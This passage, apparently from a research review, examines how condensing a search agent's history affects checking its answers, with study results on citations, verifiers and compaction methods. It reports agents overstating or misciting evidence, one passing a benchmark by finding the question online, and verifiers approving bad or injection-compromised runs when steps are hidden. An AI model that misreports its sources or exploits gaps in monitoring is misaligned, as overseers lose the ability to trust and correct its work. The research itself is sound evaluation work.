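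> H. Marrow, a civil engineer, wrote *The Cottage Hive* (1924). He designed the steam crane at Port Harrick, which worked until 1953.

The second sentence is premature, since only hearsay connects Marrow to the crane. Another version of the summary could have the same wording but link each sentence to its source.

| Question | Full history | Summary with links | Summary without links |
|---|---|---|---|
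| Is "Marrow" right? | With an answer key or a new search | With an answer key or a new search | With an answer key or a new search |
| Do the sources support it? | Can check | Can check while the pages are online | Cannot check |
| Was the search sound? | Can check | Cannot check | Cannot check |

A benchmark program compares "Marrow" with a stored answer, so it needs no evidence. A user has no stored answer and must either search again or judge the answer by the evidence.

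Without links, the verifier can see only that the two sentences would answer the question if they were true. Links let the verifier open the history society's page and find within a minute that the attribution is hearsay, but they lead only to pages the compactor cited. The verifier can't tell from either version that the agent ruled out E. Lorne based on one obituary or that it never opened the port authority's archive. A reasoning summary might mention both, but the verifier would have to trust the agent's account.

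A right answer can also come from an unsound search. In Chen and colleagues' Case C, one executor succeeded by finding a web page that reproduced the benchmark question. This run would pass a check against the stored answer, but someone reading the history would see that the agent had not worked the answer out.

### Do the cited pages support the claims?

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had agents built on 14 models write reports with links. A program matched each link to the sentences it was meant to support and fetched the page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same subject and whether it supported the facts stated. For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and 81% to 96% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini worst. A reader who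 only checks that a link opens a page on the right subject will therefore miss most of the failures.

Support also fell as the agents searched more. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls for two models:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
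| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Throughout, more than 92% of the links worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, which is plausible, but the method may exaggerate the problem. When a link came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the preceding sentences without links, including some the agent may not have meant it to support. A claim also failed if the judge was uncertain. The study mentions 130 queries, but every model's rate of producing a usable report is a multiple of one-thirtieth, so each model probably answered only 30.

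Other benchmarks give very different results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's research agent to 94% for Claude with search, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. It adds that such scores are too high if they leave out invented web addresses, which it puts at 3% to 13% of those cited.

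Part of the variation comes from differences in what counts as support. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) grades answers in levels. At the lowest level, a claim passes if it cites a retrieved document on the same subject. Only the higher levels test whether the claim goes beyond what the document says. A yes-or-no judgement of support can also miss such overstatement, because a page may support only part of a claim, or support it only under certain conditions.

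*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measured overstatement directly. It calls a conclusion "smoothed" if some of the cited evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole warrants something weaker or narrower. For each main conclusion in a report, one model collected supporting passages from all the cited documents, and another looked for passages that limited or contradicted it. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. In one example, a report concluded that one image-generation method looked more promising than its rival. The cited paper on that method reported that it won in human ratings, but a table in the same paper showed the rival ahead on another test.

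Singha Roy and colleagues treat scores of 3 or more as materially misleading. At least 22% of conclusions scored that high for each of the seven systems on each of the four question sets. On the largest set, the share was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. These figures depend on how strictly a model separates misleading simplifications from harmless ones, so the differences between systems are more informative than the levels. Singha Roy and colleagues partly blame the practice of citing pages without opening them, since Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited. But Luna was one of the two systems that smoothed least, so this can't explain much of the difference between systems.

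None of these measurements compares the same agent with and without a condensed history. The closest evidence comes from Hirsch and colleagues' study of three research systems. Citations supported 58.7% of the statements in the final reports from Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in those from MS-Agent and 7.1% in those from TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the number of an internal note instead of a web page. The note is a summary that only the system can open.

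In AI-Q, one component reads the condensed search results and writes notes for the component that assembles the report. When Hirsch and colleagues sampled sentences from these notes, 70.8% contained an unsupported statement or a citation error. They then replaced the notes with word-for-word extracts from the cited pages. On 50 questions, the share of supported statements rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the share of citations that supported their statements rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The quality score of the reports barely changed (52.4 against 52.6). The gains are encouraging but uncertain, because the standard errors were about 4 points for supported statements and 2 to 3 points for citations. A much easier change, an instruction to use only information with a citation, raised the share of supported statements about as much, to 69.6%.

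Sources can also disappear when an agent rewrites its own text. According to *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), OpenAI's research agent lost an average of 7.0 supported claims and 11.2 citations when it revised a report. When another agent, Sonar, revised its drafts after reflecting on them, 68% of the new reports contained no citations.

### Judging the same run with some of its steps hidden

A verifier needs the record of what the agent did to judge whether a search was sound. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured what happens when part of that record is missing. They showed a verifier each finished run in full, then hid some of the steps and asked for the same judgement again. Finally, they restored the hidden steps. The run, the question and the correct verdict stayed the same, so only the visible evidence changed.

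They hid steps in three ways, each modelled on something that real systems do:

- Grouping: several tool calls and their results appear as one larger action.
- Delegation: part of the run appears as the work of a sub-agent, whose individual steps are not visible.
- Compaction: a marker replaces an earlier part of the run, while recent steps remain in full.

The runs came from four benchmarks. The verifier had to judge whether a particular step was correct (250 cases), whether a run was safe (758), which of two runs was better (441), or whether an agent had done its task without obeying malicious instructions planted in its data (754). Seven models served as verifiers, including Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Maverick.

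Each model used four checking procedures. A direct verifier simply gave a verdict. An evidence-demanding verifier first decided whether the visible evidence was sufficient and abstained if it was not. A requesting verifier could request one hidden part before deciding. A deliberating verifier reviewed the evidence-demanding verifier's judgement using the same evidence and could keep or change it.

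The main measure covers only judgements that were correct when the verifier saw the full record:

$$\text{loss rate} = \frac{\text{correct with the full record, but wrong or missing after hiding}}{\text{correct with the full record}}$$

The loss rate was 20.3% under compaction, 31.0% under grouping and 30.9% under delegation. These totals combine wrong verdicts with missing ones, and the mix depended on the procedure:

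| Procedure | Compaction: wrong verdict | Compaction: no verdict | Grouping: wrong verdict | Grouping: no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 13.2% | 0.9% | 15.8% | 0.7% |
| Evidence-demanding | 10.9% | 7.8% | 10.6% | 24.0% |
| Requesting | 13.2% | 5.0% | 17.5% | 7.5% |
| Deliberating | 11.6% | 19.1% | 9.4% | 39.9% |
| All procedures | 12.2% | 8.0% | 13.4% | 17.7% |

The instructions explain much of this pattern. The direct verifier has to choose between "pass" and "fail", even if the decisive step is hidden. The evidence-demanding verifier must abstain when the evidence is insufficient, and the deliberating verifier must also check whether anything necessary is hidden. Their total loss rates are higher than the direct verifier's, but an abstention, unlike a wrong verdict, shows the user that the run needs another look. Under compaction, demanding evidence reduced wrong verdicts only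 slightly, from 13.2% to 10.9%, so most of the extra abstentions replaced correct verdicts. The comparison is approximate because each procedure's percentages are calculated over the judgements it initially got right.

Hiding steps also made verifiers too lenient. On the two benchmarks with a clear good or bad verdict, direct verifiers approved 41.3% of the bad runs they had correctly rejected with the full record, but rejected only 6.6% of the good runs they had correctly approved. This would be expected if the hidden steps contained the misconduct and the visible ones looked normal. The other procedures approved 24.8% to 29.4% of the bad runs. These figures combine all three ways of hiding steps.

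The verifier that could request hidden steps had a higher loss rate under compaction than the direct verifier, at 18.2% against 14.1%. It requested steps in only 24.3% of the compacted cases, and may often have failed to recognise that important evidence was missing. Further deliberation did more harm than good. With steps hidden, the audit corrected 8.7% of wrong or missing judgements but spoiled 28.5% of correct ones.

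### How much of the loss comes from missing evidence

When Sheshanarayana and Goli restored the hidden steps, verifiers recovered 85.5% of the lost judgements overall and 79.8% for compaction alone. But restoring the steps also led verifiers to misjudge 4.9% of the compacted cases they had judged correctly without them.

The restored record contains everything that the original did, so missing evidence can't explain the errors that remain. Of every 1,000 judgements that were correct with the full record, 203 are wrong or missing after compaction. After restoration, 41 of those 203 are still wrong or missing, and verifiers now get 39 of the other 797 wrong. These 80 judgements differ from the original ones although no evidence is missing, perhaps because the layout changed or because models don't always give the same verdict twice. Subtracting the 80 from the 203 losses leaves about 123 that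 missing evidence would account for, a loss rate of roughly 12% instead of 20%.

Two smaller experiments, with two models and two of the benchmarks, point the same way. Tripling the amount of hidden evidence, from about 25% to 75% of the chosen part of the run, raised the loss rate by only 3 to 8 points. In the other experiment, Sheshanarayana and Goli returned different amounts of information after a judgement had failed:

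| What the verifier received | Lost judgements recovered |
|---|---|
| The same incomplete record again | 22.5% to 33.1% |
| The hidden actions and tools in order, without their inputs or results | 34.0% to 53.9% |
| The hidden steps in full | 73.6% to 82.5% |

Up to a third of the failures disappeared when the verifier simply tried again. Recovering more of them depended heavily on seeing what the tools had returned. For a search agent, the middle row would correspond to a record showing that it ran a search and opened three pages, but not the query or the pages' contents.

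Many of the initially correct judgements may also have been lucky. On the safety benchmark, which supplied about a third of the cases, verifiers with the full record mostly scored between 51% and 66%, where giving the same verdict every time would score 50%. A judgement that was partly luck could easily change with any change to the record.

The result applies only indirectly to search agents that write summaries. The compaction condition uses a marker instead of a written summary, so it measures the effect of missing evidence, not misleading evidence. A real summary would preserve some of the hidden information, which should reduce the losses. But the marker makes it clear to the verifier that something is missing. A fluent summary that includes the claim that Marrow designed the crane gives no such signal, and even a verifier that demands evidence might accept it as sufficient. Nobody has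 tested which effect is larger. Most of the tasks are also not web searches, and many of the verdicts concern an agent's conduct, so the experiment is more informative about checking whether a search was sound than about checking whether its answer was right.

### Choosing among several attempts

Some systems run the same search several times and have a model produce one final answer. This model has to judge which answer is right without an answer key, and the full histories of eight runs are usually too long for it to read. Designers have tried both giving it summaries and letting it look things up in the original records.

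*PARALLELMUSE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to condense each of eight attempts into a report on how the agent divided up the problem, which tools it used, what each one contributed, and how it reached its answer. A model then compares the eight reports and writes the final answer. Its instructions are to judge the coherence of the reasoning rather than simply follow the majority. It makes no further tool calls, because Li and colleagues consider the information about sources in the reports sufficient.

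On 200 BrowseComp questions, accuracy was:

| Model | Average single attempt | Majority vote | Vote weighted by confidence | ParallelMuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.9% | 44.0% | 41.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34.9% | 48.5% | 48.0% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.2% | 30.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% |

ParallelMuse beat the better of the two votes by 3 to 9 points. Part of this margin comes from its more efficient way of generating attempts, but Li and colleagues report that comparing summaries still gave the largest gain when every method used the same kind of independent attempts. When GPT-5 wrote and compared the reports, accuracy on GPT-OSS-20B's attempts rose from 49.0% to 55.5%.

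The reports use up to 99% less text than the histories, and Li and colleagues call this compression lossless because a report keeps everything needed to derive the answer. But it leaves out irrelevant results, ineffective reasoning and fruitless tool calls, which a verifier would need to judge how thorough the search had been. In the crane example, a report on an attempt that ended with "Marrow" could omit Lorne and still count as lossless. The evidence also somewhat overstates how much of a history is redundant, since GPT-4.1 was given the correct answer when it decided which people, places and other items had been useful, and a compactor in normal use doesn't have that answer.

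In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) keep the original records and give the final model tools for reading them. Their system, AggAgent, usually begins by reading all the proposed answers. It can then search an attempt for particular words and read any range of steps in full, including what the tools returned. In the crane example, it could search all the attempts for "Port Harrick" and find the words "which some attribute to Marrow".

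Lee and colleagues compared AggAgent with a version of ParallelMuse's method, using the same eight attempts and the same model for each. They also tested a model that saw only the final answers. Averaging their results separately for four benchmarks with short answers and two that require long reports gives:

| Model and type of task | Final answers only | Summaries | Original records (AggAgent) |
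|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, short answers | 50.7 | 52.0 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, short answers | 62.1 | 62.4 | 64.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, short answers | 65.9 | 66.5 | 68.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, reports | 26.3 | 19.5 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, reports | 34.2 | 30.2 | 38.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, reports | 32.9 | 28.6 | 34.9 |

For questions with short answers, access to the original records added only about 2 points over summaries. On BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus, the gain was one or two questions out of 150. On long reports, the gain was 6 to 17 points, and summaries did worse than the final answers alone. A report needs details from several attempts, and a summary written to explain one answer leaves out many of them.

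Reading the records was also cheaper. At eight attempts, AggAgent added 5.7% to the cost of running the searches, while summarising added 41% because a model has to read every history in full.

Unlike the summary method, AggAgent works from original text and can decide what to read next. To separate the effects of these two differences, Lee and colleagues tested a model that received the final answers and a single batch of original passages, with no chance to look for more. Across all six benchmarks, the best version of this setup scored 44.5, 52.1 and 56.3 with the three models, compared with 41.2, 51.7 and 53.9 for summaries and 47.9, 55.8 and 57.3 for AggAgent. Original passages helped even without further reading, though only slightly for Qwen3.5-122B, and the ability to follow up on disagreements added another 1 to 4 points.

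In another test, Lee and colleagues hid the agents' reasoning and left only their actions and the tool results. The average score fell by 2.8 points for GLM-4.7-Flash and 1.3 for Qwen3.5-122B, and barely changed for MiniMax-M2.5. A capable model can apparently judge an attempt from the retrieved evidence without seeing the agent's reasoning, which is useful because the agent may be overconfident.

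A model with access to the evidence can still ignore or misread it. Lee and colleagues examined 19 expert-level benchmark questions on which AggAgent failed although at least one attempt was right. In 13, AggAgent had found the correct information but ignored or misinterpreted it. It had failed to find the decisive passage in only 2.

*TRACE* (Zhou, Xiong and Tan, 2026) picks one of the answers from several attempts at a question instead of having a language model write a final answer. It uses an existing model only to convert the question, the searches, the text they returned and the proposed answers into lists of numbers, which a small trained program uses to score each attempt. The program links attempts that found the same document, but keeps track of which search found it in each attempt. With 16 attempts per question, TRACE averaged 78.6% on three search benchmarks, 3.1 points above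 a majority vote. On simpler questions, it slightly outperformed language models that combined the attempts, scoring 45.2% against 43.9% in one comparison and 49.2% against 48.0% in another. It returns an answer and a score but no explanation, so a user who wants to know whether the evidence supports the answer still has to open the record of the chosen attempt.

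## Ways of condensing that keep the evidence recoverable

The stored transcript of a search usually still contains the evidence that a summary left out, but the summary often doesn't show where to find it. Some systems therefore keep the original text available to the agent. Others cut text without rewriting it, test each summary before the agent relies on it, or train the model that writes the summaries. Their designers mostly wanted to help the agent finish its task, a goal that only partly overlaps with helping someone check the answer.

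### Keeping the originals within reach

Tan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *QRAE*, divide search results into two groups. The agent sees the snippets on a whitelist, in their original wording, while the rest wait in a cache outside its context. After each search:

1. The program adds the new snippets to the cache, leaving out duplicates.
2. If the cache holds at least as many snippets as one search returns (five or ten), the program scores that many, starting with those it has scored least often.
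3. It averages each snippet's scores so far and moves the best ones to the whitelist, three if a search returns five and five if it returns ten.
4. The others stay in the cache and compete again after later searches.

The scores come from the agent's own model. A model has many attention heads, each of which distributes attention over the input differently. Tan and colleagues looked for heads that attend strongly to the words of the answer when the model is given a passage followed by a question. They used 100 examples per model and kept two to five heads.

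To score a batch, the program has the model read the snippets once with the question at the end and once without it. It subtracts the second set of attention values from the first and keeps only the increases. If $p(u)$ is the share of a snippet's total increase that falls on token $u$, and the snippet has $n$ tokens, its score for one head is

$$\frac{-\sum_{u} p(u)\log p(u)}{\log n}.$$

The score measures how evenly the question raises attention across the tokens in a snippet. It is the entropy of the tokens' shares of that increase, divided by the largest possible entropy and averaged over the chosen attention heads. For a 16-token snippet about the steam crane, the score is 0 if the question raises attention only to the word "crane", log 4 / log 16, or 0.5, if it raises attention equally to four tokens, and 1 if it raises attention equally to all 16. The idea is that a useful statement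 usually involves several relevant words, such as a name, a relation and a date, whereas an accidental match raises attention to only one.

The score ignores the size of the increase, so a snippet with a small, even increase could rank above one with a large, uneven increase. In tests it still worked better than adding up the increases. When the search model DeepDiver-7B kept three snippets out of five, the entropy score retained 83.2% of the snippets with evidence and the sum retained 79.5%. A random choice would retain 60%.

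About one useful snippet in six fails at the first attempt, and the cache allows it to be tried again. On BrowseComp-Plus, an average of 4.4 snippets per run reached the whitelist late, of which 1.3 contained evidence. When Tan and colleagues instead discarded every snippet that failed the first time, accuracy fell from 17.2% to 14.9% and token use rose from 54,000 to 129,000 per question, probably because the agent had to search again for what had been discarded.

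The table compares QRAE with the full search results and with ACON, which uses GPT-4.1-mini to rewrite long results at about half their length.

| Model and benchmark | Full results | Rewritten (ACON) | QRAE | Tokens, full results | Tokens, QRAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDiver-7B, BrowseComp-Plus | 13.8% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 177,000 | 54,000 |
| DeepDiver-7B, xBench-DeepSearch | 38.0% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 319,000 | 117,000 |
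| DeepDiver-7B, FRAMES | 40.9% | 39.5% | 42.8% | 140,000 | 94,000 |
| DeepDiver-7B, SimpleQA | 79.6% | 80.4% | 82.2% | 74,000 | 45,000 |
| OpenResearcher-30B, BrowseComp-Plus | 53.2% | 49.4% | 53.0% | 1,981,000 | 1,453,000 |
| OpenPangu-92B, BrowseComp-Plus | 54.9% | 50.1% | 55.3% | 1,077,000 | 660,000 |

QRAE was more accurate than rewriting in all six comparisons, by 1.8 to 5.2 points, although a better compactor than GPT-4.1-mini might have narrowed the gap. Only the weakest model was clearly more accurate with QRAE than with the full results. For the two larger models, QRAE mainly saved tokens, much as Zhang and colleagues found when they masked old results.

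With this method, the context still grows, though at roughly half the rate, because snippets never leave the whitelist. The program also needs the model's attention values, which companies that sell access to a model do not normally provide. The scoring uses a single query, apparently the user's question, and ignores the agent's reasoning. In the crane example, the agent's suspicion of E. Lorne would not raise the score of a snippet about him.

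*DAGent* (Liu, Sun and Tan, 2026) lets the agent ask for the original text. A planner splits the question into subtasks and gives each to a separate worker. Each worker ends by writing a summary with its answer, a brief explanation, the main steps, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a list of uncertainties. The program also stores the worker's full transcript. Later workers receive only the summaries of the subtasks they depend on, but they can call a recall tool, specifying one of those subtasks and the information they need. A model then reads that subtask's transcript and returns the relevant parts, with a document number, web address or exact quotation for every claim, or reports that it found nothing.

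Suppose one worker reports that Marrow probably designed the crane, with a confidence of 0.6. A later worker could ask how the history society's page describes his role and get back the words "which some attribute to Marrow".

DAGent also requires its planner to act on doubts. The planner marks each finished subtask as successful, uncertain or not found, and if the result is weak, it must normally order another attempt with a different search strategy. With Qwen3-32B on BrowseComp-Plus, it marked 54.3% of subtasks as uncertain or not found. The labelled fields that Kwon tested preserve doubts but do not require any action on them.

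When Liu and colleagues removed the transcripts, and with them the recall tool, accuracy fell from 47.3% to 43.3% on BrowseComp-Plus, from 55.3% to 52.4% on GAIA and from 65.0% to 63.0% on xBench-DeepSearch. The drops total 11 questions out of 353, with one run per question, so chance could explain part of the difference. A worker can recall only the subtasks it directly depends on. The published algorithm returns only the answer field of the last summary, so the user may never learn of a doubt that remains at the end.

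Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression*, choose a form for each detail separately. Before every model call, their program lists what the agent still has to do, including tool calls that need an input, stated plans, requirements for the final answer and checks. It then traces backwards to find which earlier details these depend on, and gives each detail one of four treatments:

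- Exact: the original value stays, because a later step must use it literally.
- Summary: a short account replaces the text.
- Pointer: a reference to the stored original replaces the text.
- Drop: the model sees nothing, although the program keeps the original.

The program keeps a detail exact if one use requires a summary and another requires the original, or if it cannot determine what a later step needs. It also looks up how such details were treated in similar successful runs, and adopts that treatment if it keeps more. In the crane example, the program might keep the year 1953 exact, replace the society's page with a pointer, and replace Lorne's obituary with a summary.

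With GPT-5.4 mini, this method perfectly completed 19.0% of 200 long tasks on live websites, compared with 7.5% for the full history and 5.0% for periodic summaries. On PinchBench, a set of 147 office, research and programming tasks, it scored 87.6, compared with 72.6 for the full history and 81.4 for summaries, and used about a quarter fewer input tokens than the full history. Replacing every pointer with the exact text used 10.9% more input tokens and left the score almost unchanged, at 87.1.

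Neither benchmark measures whether an answer's evidence survives. Prose is also harder to divide into details than tool output, and the program keeps whatever it cannot classify. But a developer who wants checkable answers could require a source for every claim in the final answer, and the program would then treat web addresses as details that a later step needs. Zhuang and colleagues did not test this.

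### Cutting without rewriting

A method that only deletes text cannot invent a sentence. Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, apply this to coding agents. The history grows until it reaches a set length, and the program then shortens it by fixed rules:

| Part of the history | What the program keeps |
|---|---|
| Instructions and task | Everything |
| The most recent turns | Everything |
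| Older reasoning | The first 300 characters of each step |
| Older tool calls | A short signature, such as the tool's name and the file |
| Older tool results | Everything if they have 500 characters or fewer, otherwise nothing |
| What an earlier compaction left | Nothing |

The last rule distinguishes the method from ordinary compaction, in which each summary builds on the previous one. If $L_t$ is the text the agent has added since the last compaction, the shortened history is

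$$C_t = \text{Cut}(L_t),$$

and $C_{t-1}$ disappears. Repeated rewriting can't distort anything, but whatever the agent has not repeated is gone after two compactions. Nguyen and colleagues accept this because a coding agent can read its files again.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Kimi K2.6 solved 61.4% with a limit of 16,000 tokens, compared with 55.5% when a model wrote summaries and 59.2% with the full history. Each task cost $0.19, against $0.26 with summaries and $0.40 with the full history. The advantage over summaries was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where Kimi K2.7 solved 71.3% versus 70.3% and GLM 5.2 solved 72.6% versus 70.3%. Keeping only the most recent turns did slightly better than either, but cost more than using the full history.

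Nobody has tested the method on search, and there are reasons to expect it to do worse there. Most web pages exceed 500 characters, so the first compaction would remove their text. The second would remove the call that opened the page, including the address. In the crane search, the agent could then lose both the book and the crane unless it had mentioned them again in the meantime. Existing search experiments do not show whether the method would work, because Zhang and colleagues' masking kept all of the agent's reasoning and Yen and colleagues' deletion kept none of it.

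Text kept in its original wording can also mislead if it is cut in the wrong place. An agent might begin a step with "Marrow looks like the designer of the crane", then discuss the dates for several sentences before noting that the attribution is hearsay. Keeping only the first 300 characters would preserve the guess without the doubt, which is premature commitment even though no words were changed.

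### Does the agent know when to look?

A common objection to storing originals is that an agent must know something is missing before it will look it up. The objection applies to some designs much more than others, as the available figures show:

| Method and task | What brings the text back | How often |
|---|---|---|
| QRAE, BrowseComp-Plus | The program, automatically | 4.4 snippets per question |
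| DAGent, BrowseComp-Plus | A worker's request | 0.33 requests per question |
| CliffCompaction, software repairs | The agent reopens a file | 15.9 times per repair |
| Written summaries, the same repairs | The agent reopens a file | 13.3 times per repair |
| Full history, the same repairs | The agent reopens a file | 10.9 times per repair |

DAGent's workers seldom used the recall tool, calling it at least once on 22.0% of BrowseComp-Plus questions, 13.6% of GAIA questions and 11.0% of xBench-DeepSearch questions. With about 12 subtasks per BrowseComp-Plus question, workers made one request for every 36 subtasks. If the accuracy lost without transcripts is due to the missing tool, the tool decided the outcome for about one in five of the questions on which workers used it. Either the summaries were usually sufficient and workers requested transcripts when it mattered, or workers missed many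 occasions when a request would have helped. Counting the failed subtasks whose missing evidence was in a stored transcript would distinguish between these explanations, but Liu and colleagues do not report that count.

The comparison on software repairs is more informative because the files were equally available under every method. Compared with keeping the full history, agents reopened files about five more times per repair when CliffCompaction had removed the text, but only 2.4 more times when a summary had replaced it. With summaries, they also opened slightly fewer new files. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an agent returns to the source when text is obviously missing but accepts a plausible paraphrase without checking it.

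A good summary would also reduce rereading, because it would supply what the agent needs. If that were the reason, agents with summaries should have solved at least as many tasks. They solved fewer with both models, which favours Nguyen and colleagues' explanation, though the differences are small. Sheshanarayana and Goli's verifiers seldom requested hidden steps, which also supports the objection.

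QRAE largely avoids the problem because the program returns snippets without needing a request. A simple remedy for summaries would be to state what they leave out. From a note such as "one sentence kept from a 3,000-word page, which also names E. Lorne", the agent could see that text is missing and why it might return to the page. No experiment has tested such notes on search.

### Testing a summary before the agent relies on it

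Once a summary has replaced the history, the agent bases its later steps on the summary, so errors in the summary are hard to detect from those steps. *Slipstream* addresses this by letting the agent continue with the full history after it reaches the length limit, while a compactor writes the summary in parallel. On BrowseComp, the agent completes an average of 2.1 further steps before the summary is ready. A judge, by default the same model as the agent, compares the summary with these steps, which the agent took with its full history available.

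The judge gives two scores from 0 to 10. One measures whether the summary contains the facts that the new steps rely on, and the other measures whether the tasks it lists as open match what the agent did next. If the average is at least 7, the agent continues from the summary and the new steps. Otherwise the system repairs the summary using the judge's diagnosis.

In one failure that the check should catch, an agent was looking for a first name shared by two people in different industries whose mothers also shared a name. It had partly verified Tom, the correct answer, and had two other candidates, Declan and Brian. The summary listed only Declan and Brian as awaiting verification, so the agent never returned to Tom. With the full history, it would have continued verifying Tom next, and a judge could have noticed that the summary did not mention him.

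On BrowseComp, Slipstream raised accuracy over ordinary compaction by 1.3 to 4.6 percentage points in all six combinations of model and length limit. The percentages are consistent with a set of 150 questions, so these gains amount to two to seven questions. Running the compactor in parallel also shortened runs by 11% to 40% across search and coding.

The evidence that the judge caused the gains is weaker for search than for coding. The experiment that removed the judge used only coding tasks, where the judge accounted for nearly all of the improvement. On BrowseComp, the judge rejected 1.0% to 3.5% of summaries. If each run had five compactions, between 5% and 16% of runs would include a rejection, and repairs would have to turn a large share of those runs from failures into successes to produce a gain of 4.6 points. The agent also keeps its newest steps in full after the switch, which might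 help search even though it did not help coding.

As a safeguard for evidence, the check has three gaps:

- The judge sees the summary and the next steps but not the history. It can miss a false statement or a lost source if the agent does not need the point within the next two or three steps. If the agent is about to check who designed the crane, a summary that presents Marrow as the designer should lose marks for its plan. If the agent is about to look up the book's date, the error could pass.
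- The two scores can offset each other. A summary with 10 for its plan and 4 for its facts averages 7 and passes, although the judge's instructions define a 4 as lacking key information.
- The measurements behind the short test period count errors that change the agent's behaviour. On BrowseComp, 97% of these appeared at the first step. An omission that affects only someone checking the answer would never appear in this count.

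A developer could address the first gap by also giving the judge the original pages for the claims in the summary, though the judge would then have more to read. That would test whether the evidence supports the summary, which is separate from whether the agent can continue.

### Training on the final answer

A system can also train its model to write summaries that lead to correct answers. Wu and colleagues trained the agents in ReSum but left the compactor unchanged, whereas DAGent trains the workers, which write their own summaries. If the final answer is right, workers whose results fed into it, directly or through other subtasks, receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0.5. If it is wrong, all workers receive 0.

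This training, which also penalises invalid plans, raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 40.0% to 49.6%. A version that gave every worker the same reward and left out the penalty raised it to 46.0%. Part of either gain may come from better searching or planning, which the training also covers.

Rewarding a model for correct answers encourages it to keep the facts an answer depends on, but doesn't directly encourage it to keep sources or expressions of doubt. If two summaries both lead to the correct answer, "Marrow", they earn the same reward even if only one includes the page's address and the words "some attribute". When space is limited, training may even favour the summary that omits them.

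Sometimes the reward actively favours removing a doubt. Suppose a compactor can present a guess as fact, so that the agent answers at once, or keep the doubt, so that the agent checks further and sometimes runs out of steps. With invented figures:

| Summary | Right | Wrong | No answer | Average reward, 1 for a right answer | Average reward if a wrong answer also costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
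| Guess presented as fact | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Doubt kept | 56% | 24% | 20% | 0.56 | 0.32 |

Rewarding only right answers would train the compactor to leave out expressions of doubt, even though keeping them avoids 16 wrong answers in every 100. Adding a penalty for wrong answers would train it to keep them. With other figures, checking doubtful claims could produce more right answers, and then either reward would train the compactor to keep the doubt. Training it to keep sources requires a separate reward, such as one that depends on whether the cited pages support the answer.

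DAGent's training also changed what the record contains. The number of subtasks per question fell from 12.2 to 10.3, and the share that did not feed into the answer fell from 25% to 16%. This makes the agent more efficient, and many of the dropped subtasks may have been useless. But an agent would also use subtasks of this kind to investigate and reject a rival such as Lorne. Liu and colleagues do not report whether the trained model rejected fewer rivals or whether its stated confidence became more accurate.
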